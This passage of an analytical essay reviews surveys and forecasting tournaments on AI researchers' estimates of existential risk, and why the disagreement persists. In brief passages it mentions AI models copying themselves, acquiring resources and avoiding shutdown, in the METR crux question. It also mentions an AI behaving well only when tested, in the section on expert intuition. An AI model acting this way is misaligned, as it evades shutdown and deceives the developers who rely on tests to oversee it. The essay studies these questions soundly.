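Wording had a much larger effect on dates. One group estimated when machines would surpass people at every task, and its combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another group estimated when machines would be able to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and its combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap of almost seventy years.

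Ezra Karger and colleagues found an even larger effect when they asked college graduates about existential risk from AI. They gave some of the graduates the odds of various unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X". Those graduates gave answers nearly a million times lower than the others' answers. If AI researchers reacted in the same way, their 5% estimate might mean little more than "unlikely".

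AI Impacts doubts that respondents who answered 5% meant 0.0001%, or one in a million, because someone who meant that and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of superhuman machines also gave a higher median (9%) than those who had thought little (5%), though they had probably come across more examples of rare events. These are good reasons to think that most respondents did not mean one in a million, but they don't show that respondents had worked out a figure before they saw the question.

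*four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* goes further and argues that most machine-learning researchers will give such a probability on a survey without having a state of mind that it represents well. The inconsistent answers about loss of control support this, but the steady median over seven years suggests that the answers are not arbitrary. It would be unwise to read much into the difference between one researcher's 5% and another's 10%, though the difference between 1% and 50% is too large to dismiss.

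### Who chose to answer

In 2023, AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take its survey, but he declined after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argued that the framing of the questions promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

In reply to the charge that its survey presented researchers only with catastrophic risks, AI Impacts says that half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction. That answers the charge, but every respondent was eventually asked about extinction, so we can't tell from the survey how many would have raised the subject themselves.

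Dietterich's refusal also suggests that sceptics may look at the questions and leave, which would make the remaining answers too pessimistic. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. In the worst case, where all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the share who put it at 5% or more would fall from 58% to 49%, and the median would drop to just below 5%. AI Impacts points out that the survey first mentioned extinction on its third page, and that many of these people had probably left by then.

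The 85% who never responded matter more. If exactly half of all the researchers contacted would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, that half would need to be only about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the others to produce the survey's 58%. A fairly mild response bias could therefore have raised the median to 5%. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, the true share would be about 31%, which is still a large minority.

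To limit this bias, AI Impacts described the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and offered payment, which gave people with no interest in AI risk a reason to take part. The team also looked up public information about samples of respondents and non-respondents. Women, industry researchers and highly cited authors were less likely to respond, but the highly cited authors who did respond were about as worried as other respondents.

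The most useful check is to look at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of superhuman machines. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. Only about a tenth of all respondents had thought about these effects "a great deal". Committed safety researchers therefore can't have produced the result by themselves. But the check doesn't rule out a milder bias among researchers with no special interest in the subject, since some of them may have skipped the survey because they find all talk of future AI tiresome.

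Surveys by other teams have found broadly similar results. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, in which 524 of the 2,652 machine-learning researchers invited took part. Their median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers who study language with computers. The 327 who took part made up about 5% of the target group, and 36% of them agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The exact median is uncertain, but serious concern is clearly not limited to a handful of researchers.

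### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) seems to contradict this. The University College London (UCL) team invited 99,516 randomly chosen authors of AI papers on arXiv to take a survey in June and July 2024. It analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the people invited. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Respondents were not paid.

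The team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for a probability. Researchers sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, placing some answers in more than one. Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. More mentioned malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%), jobs (7.1%) or hype about AI (5.1%).

The category for existential risk may be too narrow, because another 4.0% of answers were about aligning or controlling AI. Adding the categories for advanced AI, disempowerment and unspecified safety fears brings the total to at most 12%, so nearly nine in ten researchers still named something else.

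Both results can be true because a person's greatest worry need not be their only serious one. Someone might give extinction a 5% chance but name false information as their greatest worry because they are almost certain that AI will flood the internet with it. The 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which the median estimate for extinction was 5%, contains evidence of this. When 1,345 of its respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, 86% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh by the share who called it an extreme concern.

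Karanam's article about the UCL survey, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, goes too far in concluding that the survey "suggests not". Karanam, who did most of the sorting, had only people's top worries to work from. Someone could be concerned about existential risk and still name a different top worry.

Still, the UCL result is some evidence about how seriously researchers take the 5%. Extinction would be far worse than misinformation, so we might expect someone who firmly believed in a 5% chance of extinction to put it first. Perhaps many researchers give the number without really believing it, or worry most about harms they can already see and act on. Or the UCL respondents, who included people applying AI in other fields, may have thought extinction less likely. Asking the same people both questions would help separate these explanations.

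The two teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had a special ability to predict the future, and leaves them no room to describe the risks in their own way. AI Impacts points out that UCL had a much lower response rate, reported no measures against biased participation and excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts has the better sample, but UCL's question is better for finding out what worries researchers without prompting them.

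Part of the disagreement about danger is evidently about whether artificial general intelligence will exist at all. About half of the UCL team's respondents (51%) thought it was inevitable, although the team left the term undefined. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry of 5% of those who agreed and 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry of 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who disagreed.

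### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Field surveyed 111 people, about a tenth of those invited, to test how well they knew various technical terms and to look for other beliefs that divide researchers. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, and the others were doctoral students, LinkedIn contacts or fellows of a safety programme. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements and were split on several: 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, 35% that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and 51% that advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control.

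Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that they could switch it off and that others exaggerate the danger. Those who expected AI to act more like an agent tended to disagree on both points and were more familiar with ideas from AI safety. One such idea is "scalable oversight", which refers to ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

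Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments rather than rejecting them. If so, teaching researchers about AI safety should make them more concerned. But the correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that people overstate the risks was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion.

Concern could also lead to familiarity, because people who worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Grace and colleagues give the same warning about their finding that respondents who had thought more about the subject gave higher probabilities. In both surveys, researchers who found the arguments implausible may have stopped reading early, which would leave them unfamiliar and unconcerned.

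A few safety researchers may also have produced much of the correlation. They made up about 9% of Field's respondents and rated the statement that people overstate the risks 1.6 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.3 for academics. If they also scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, reasonable assumptions about the spread of answers would give a correlation of roughly −0.17, even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else. Field could test this by repeating the calculation without the safety researchers.

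Most respondents did not know the term "instrumental convergence", yet half of them expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, one of the idea's main predictions. Knowing the community's terms may mainly indicate that someone reads its forums.

Field also ran a small experiment, which in principle is better evidence about cause and effect. Respondents read one of four randomly assigned texts and rated the nine statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell on alignment, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to distinguish from chance, and it made little difference which text people read. This counts against the idea that researchers would be alarmed if they heard the arguments, but only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for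 each text, and a few minutes' reading is a weak substitute for months of study. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of real familiarity.

### A poll of AI safety leaders

People who work on AI risk give much higher probabilities than the 5% median in the AI Impacts survey. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting, polled attendees on "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. Nine people gave 70% or more, and nobody gave less than 5%. The organisers did not publish a response rate.

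Disagreement within this group was therefore also large, although some of it was about definitions. One respondent put the chance of extinction itself below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Others did not count a future as disempowerment if human values continued to shape it.

One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular outlook, had recommended memos by prominent people who hold it, and had then presented the poll as the view of the field's leaders. The organisers replied that an event about existential risk will naturally attract people who take the risk seriously, and that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Another critic asked whether the meeting had included the strongest dissenters from several other groups, including academic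 machine-learning researchers, MIRI and campaigners for a pause in AI development. MIRI and the pause campaigners are often more pessimistic, so a broader guest list would not necessarily have produced a lower median.

Selection could explain the entire gap between this poll and the AI Impacts survey. If only the people who gave at least 5% in the earlier list of ten invented answers had gone to work on AI risk, their median would be 15% and their mean about 27%. With a cutoff of 10%, the median would be 35% and the mean 37.5%. The real poll falls between the two, although nobody in the example has changed their mind or learned anything. Safety leaders' higher numbers are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that studying the risk makes people more worried, though safety leaders may still know more than other researchers.

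### Frontier labs and universities

Surveys seldom reveal people's reasons, so Field later worked with Raymond Douglas and David Krueger to interview researchers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports those interviews, which were mainly about AI that does AI research. The three invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest worked at other companies or non-profits.

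Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That proportion can't be applied to the whole field, because people who have chosen to work on a subject are more likely to think it matters. The interviewers found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement", and eight through conference workshops, including one on self-improving AI. The other ten came through professional contacts and recommendations.

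Participants mostly agreed that AI would first become better at programming, then handle parts of research, and eventually run whole projects. They disagreed about what would follow and when. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at frontier labs that this process would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities.

Lab researchers may be more convinced because they see how much unreleased models already help with their work. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join a frontier lab, and their employers benefit if investors share that expectation. Academics have less access to the newest models and to the computing power needed to test claims of rapid progress, although they have less money at stake. The four former lab employees have seen the inside of a lab and no longer work there, so their views might help separate these explanations, but there are far too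 few of them.

The divide does not appear in the large surveys' figures on extinction. Grace and colleagues found a median estimate of 5% in both academia and industry, and Karanam reports that about 3% of researchers in each group named existential risk as their greatest worry. In Field's earlier survey, industry researchers were slightly more likely than academics to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. But "industry" in these surveys includes many companies that don't train frontier models, and an engineer who builds a shopping website's recommendation system may have little in common with someone trying to automate research at OpenAI. A researcher can also expect explosive progress without expecting extinction. One of the concerns that participants raised most often with Field and colleagues was that such progress would concentrate power in a few hands.

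### Agreement about what to do

Researchers who disagree about the probability of catastrophe often support the same general measures. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 70% thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

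These statements are easy to accept. AI Impacts defined safety research broadly enough to include making AI systems easier to understand and studying how to maximise their public benefits, so someone who considers extinction impossible could still want more of it. More than half of respondents called Russell's version of the alignment problem very important or one of the most important problems in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

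Researchers disagree more about measures that would restrict AI developers. Almost all of the 25 people interviewed in 2025 favoured requiring or encouraging more transparency, but they were split on whether governments should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response if a company crossed them. AI Impacts also asked researchers which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five per cent chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. They answered in October 2023, and the balance may have changed since.

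## Does discussion bring the two sides closer?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has twice tested whether discussion reduces disagreement about AI risk. Each time, it brought together people with very different estimates of the risk and gave them weeks or months to persuade each other.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. They estimated how likely each danger was to kill a large part of humanity, or all of it, by 2100, and answered dozens of shorter-term questions. According to the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, participants would work in teams on explanations meant to change other people's views.

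Participants went through four stages. They first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and after that in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's summary of its reasoning and could revise their forecasts once more. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers wanted to reward both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

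Rewarding accuracy is difficult when the question is about extinction, because nobody would be alive to be paid if it happened. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* discusses whether this biased the superforecasters, who are used to being scored. The organisers partly addressed the problem by paying bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts, since they could score those predictions without waiting until 2100. However, someone can predict other people's forecasts well without knowing whether those forecasts are right.

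The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 12% chance that it would cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 2.13%.

Members of each group also disagreed with one another. Nearly all of the 29 AI experts put the chance of extinction between 0.1% and near certainty. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer. That ratio exaggerates their disagreement, since someone who says one in a million would probably make the same decisions as someone who says one in a trillion. The AI experts were further apart in percentage points.

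Morris, who works at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that on the most divisive questions, including extinction from AI, participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, even the most active participants rarely changed their minds. The institute had expected discussion to bring the estimates together.

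Experts and superforecasters agreed on many questions about the next few years, so the outcomes could do little to show which group was right about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later scored some of these forecasts and found no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. Participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks, so part of the disagreement was probably about how easily humanity could die out from any cause.

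In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon prove them wrong. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. Both findings fit this explanation, but the first would also fit a sincere belief that AI will be fairly safe for some years and then very dangerous.

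The tournament may have been a bad place to change anyone's mind. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A participant described waiting more than a week for feedback from about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates and forgetting the details by the time it came. Another could not recall a comment thread of this kind ever changing their beliefs. Critics also suspected that many superforecasters had not had time to absorb the case for AI risk.

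### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

To test these objections, the institute ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that they recruited 11 sceptics who, in the tournament, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction and had explained their reasons well. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected all of them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants.

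The study lasted eight weeks. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and questioned specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator, and tried to summarise that person's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

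Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered only human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI permanently ruled over billions of people would not count, although many researchers would call that an existential catastrophe too.

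The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, but little of this was due to discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments or the public were responding to AI, shortly after GPT-4's release. One mentioned a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

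Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main problem. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written. The sceptics knew that their opponents relied on rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment and instrumental convergence. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone was very hard and would require many things to go wrong.

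However, the way the institute recruited participants made agreement less likely. The sceptics had just spent months in a tournament with people who worried about AI, and the institute chose them because they had still given low estimates. People with less settled opinions might have changed their views more.

### How much is a crux worth?

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change a participant's mind. The institute turned 33 of the most promising into forecasting questions that would have an answer by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each, estimating the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of catastrophe they would give if it were. They spent about an hour on each of four more detailed questions.

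A crux is of little use to someone who is already sure of the answer, even if a different answer would greatly change their mind. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore weighted each possible change of mind by its probability. They also calculated how much closer each pair of opponents could expect their views to be after learning the answer.

The best crux for bringing the two sides closer was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the wild. The table shows two participants' answers, under the names the report gives them.

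| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe, before knowing the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To weight the two possible gaps, Rosenberg and colleagues needed a single probability of yes. They converted each person's probability to odds and took the geometric mean:

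√(0.15/0.85 × 0.315/0.685) ≈ 0.285, which is a probability of 0.285/1.285 ≈ 22.2%

The expected gap is then:

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

On average, knowing the answer would bring Blake and Yael about one point closer. Rosenberg and colleagues get a slightly larger figure, 5.35% of the gap or about 1.2 points, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. Their measure depends on how much more accurate each person would be if they adopted the other's probability and the other were right.

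A yes on the crux would push Blake and Yael further apart, since Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They would get closer only if the answer was no and Yael became less worried. Yael can't expect to become less worried on average, because a consistent forecaster's expected future estimate equals their present one. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points using Yael's 31.5% chance of yes, but falls to 20.9 using Blake's 15%. The crux reduces the expected gap only because they disagree about how likely a yes is and the calculation gives Blake's probability some weight.

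For the typical pair, the best near-term crux would close only about 5% of the gap. Several answers together might close more, but the institute did not ask participants about combinations. Two popular topics made no difference to the median person on either side: whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year, and whether the government would require testing of AI systems.

Sceptics' expected changes were bound to be small, because someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. But they did name events that would alarm them. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the abilities described above, but thought there was only a 1% chance of that finding.

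Each group's most informative near-term question was about people like themselves. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their estimates. A large rise in superforecasters' estimates would change the sceptics' estimates most.

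These figures are rough, partly because people may not know what would change their minds. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to have little effect on their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because politicians were paying more attention. Another question was whether AI would cause two separate events by 2030 that killed large and increasing numbers of people. Concerned participants' median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37% after ten minutes' thought, but 17% when they spent about an hour on a version of the same question.

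### The disagreements that remained

Both groups expected very capable AI by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

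Sceptics expected a long delay because they thought some tasks would still need people, progress in robotics was slow, and society might choose not to use powerful AI widely. They accepted that an AI could develop dangerous goals but saw no strong reason to think such goals more likely than others. Concerned participants expected AI to speed up its own development and thought people would be an obstacle to almost any goal it had.

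The groups were closer when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

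The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than their total because medians need not add up. The similar totals suggest that part of the dispute is about timing, but the two sides still differ greatly on extinction itself. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%.

Some disagreements were about more than AI. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for a very long time. Concerned participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. Sceptics also listed the steps needed for extinction, while concerned participants listed the steps needed for survival. Nate Soares and Joseph Carlsmith were divided by the same choice of framing. Forecasts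 about the next few years cannot settle which starting point is right.

### An hour with an audience at Harvard

A public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 changed people's minds. Soares gave a 13-minute talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections collected from colleagues and others, before the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 who completed surveys both before and after.

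Kestin and Soares adapted AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment, but told respondents to assume that companies would continue largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%. The change looks large because respondents chose from broad bands, and the median moved up one band from 40–60%. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the band midpoints, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 29 chose a higher band afterwards, 6 chose a lower one and 54 didn't change.

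Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This pattern makes sense because people who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again, although Field's experiment with short texts found no clear effect on researchers.

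The 70% figure can't be used to estimate the views of the public, or even of people at Harvard, because the audience was far from typical. People who attend a talk on why superhuman AI would kill everyone are likely to be worried already. Their median answer before the talk was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The assumption that companies would proceed unimpeded may also have raised the audience's answers.

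Self-selection affects the change less directly, because the survey compared each person's answers with their own earlier ones. But people willing to spend an evening listening to Soares may also be easier for him to persuade than those who stayed away. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If 24 or more of them left less worried, and the people who answered only the second survey hadn't changed, decreases in worry would have outnumbered increases.

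The study had no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Soares, who gave the talk and co-wrote the study, had an obvious interest in the result. Kestin and Soares interpret the accompanying rise in confidence as a sign that people had genuinely changed their minds. But any persuasive talk, even a wrong one, could make an audience more confident, and a gifted sceptic might have moved the same newcomers in the opposite direction.

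### Why the gap persists

People can interpret evidence in the same way and still end up further apart, because they start from different assumptions. Suppose a sceptic gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance and a worried researcher gives it 25%. Both agree that an alarming experimental result is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. The sceptic should then move to about 1% and the researcher to about 77%. The gap between them triples, from about 25 to 76 percentage points, although neither has been stubborn. If the result had instead been reassuring and equally strong, their estimates should have fallen to about 0.01% and 3%.

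To raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe to even 20%, this sceptic would need evidence that is about 250 times as likely to appear if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Few arguments about the distant future are that strong. Different starting assumptions can therefore explain why discussion changes people's estimates so little, though they don't explain why people start with such different assumptions.

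The two sides may differ partly in how much they trust abstract argument. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed by 2030 that a theoretical solution should work, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would stay at 0.1%. Sceptics gave little weight to theory even when it was reassuring, although their forecasts had less room to fall. They responded more to demonstrations, such as the one METR might provide. The institute has suggested studying whether people who trust theoretical arguments make better or worse forecasts in general, which could give each side a reason to trust such arguments more or less.

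The effect of social identity is harder to assess. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the two groups partly came from different communities. One commenter wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Each side would respond most if its own members changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because someone whose reasoning you trust is likely to have learned something important if they change their mind, but it could also be a sign of loyalty. To separate loyalty from trust, researchers could show participants the same argument with and without its author's affiliation.

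Lack of time is a reasonable explanation for the tournament result but a weaker one for the result of the 2023 study, where the median sceptic spent two working weeks on the subject. An hour was enough to change many newcomers' views at Harvard. Time seems to matter most when people first encounter the arguments, and much less once they can repeat both sides' case. Eight weeks may still be too short for a deeper change, since Karnofsky took several years to change his mind about MIRI's concerns.

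Of these explanations, different starting assumptions and different trust in abstract argument have the best support, because they also predict which cruxes each group chose. Loyalty may well contribute too, but neither of the institute's studies measured it separately.

### What this means for peer review

The sceptics and concerned participants gave each other's views far more attention than referees give most papers. The institute paid them by the hour, moderators kept the discussion on the main points, and everyone had to explain what would change their mind. If this discussion barely moved their estimates, two or three anonymous reports on a paper are unlikely to move estimates much.

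Referees examine particular claims, and an editor can make the author correct them. In the institute's studies, people argued about an overall probability that rested on dozens of claims, and nobody could require corrections. Review had more effect when the target was narrower, as in titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model.

More review would therefore probably improve individual arguments about AI risk without producing agreement about the size of the risk. It could even widen the gap. If a referee refutes a bad argument that the risk is small, some worried readers will become more worried, while sceptics who never relied on that argument will not change their minds. Nor would agreement prove that review had worked, since people can also converge by deferring to whoever sounds most confident.

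Journal editors could still borrow from the 2023 study by asking the author and referees of a paper on AI risk to write down, before publication, which findings in the next few years would change their estimates and by how much. Readers could later check whether the author and referees had revised their estimates as they said they would.

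## Whose forecasts about AI have proved right?

Many forecasts about AI can now be checked, although neither peer review nor discussion has shown who is right about the risk from AI. Alvin Goldman thought that track records might be a layperson's best evidence about experts. The value of a track record depends on whether people can learn to predict the subject.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

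Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that experts develop reliable intuition only if their environment is regular enough to contain useful clues and they have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. The two psychologists had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement fails, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuition works remarkably well.

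Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, because there are early signs and the nurses had seen many sick babies. By contrast, Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term forecasts of political events. Kahneman and Klein concluded that history is too complex to predict that far ahead, however much experience someone has.

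Feeling certain about a judgement is a poor guide to whether it is reliable. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman was convinced that he could predict how well candidates for officer training would do, but results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

Both conditions hold fairly well for predictions about training runs, which engineers can check quickly. They hold less well for predictions of next year's scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. Scores often follow a trend, but a new method can break it, and a forecaster gets only one new result a year. Neither condition holds for predictions about whether superhuman AI would disempower humanity. A researcher who predicts training runs reliably can therefore be unreliable about catastrophe. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is typical of professionals.

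Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. An early twentieth-century doctor reportedly often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and checked by touching the patient's tongue. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Similarly, an AI might behave well only when it is being tested, which would mislead developers who take good behaviour in tests as proof that it is safe.

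### Measuring forecast error

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the survey of NeurIPS authors also used:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecaster's probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a perfect score is 0. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that an AI will pass a coding test this year, 30% that a new AI law will pass and 10% that an AI will win a mathematics prize. The AI passes the test, the law fails and the AI wins the prize. The three squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.81, and their average is about 0.31. Someone who answered 50% each time would have scored 0.25. Most of the forecaster's error comes from the prize, which they had thought unlikely.

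The score depends on calibration and on resolution, the term *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) uses for giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, always forecasting a 30% chance of rain scores 0.21, while forecasting 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one scores 0.01. A forecaster can therefore score 0.21 without any skill at telling wet days from dry ones, so the score needs to be compared with what a simple rule would achieve on the same questions.

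### The 2022 tournament, three years later

By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on them. Those 38 questions were about AI, biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate, and both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public.

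Individual participants failed to beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

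Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
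| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these results were independent, they would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. But all four came from language models improving faster than most people expected, so it is safer to count them as roughly one result, which favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1.

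Experts predicted AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did, but they were less accurate about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts' error was larger. Because experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, their better AI forecasts may partly reflect a habit of optimism about their own subject.

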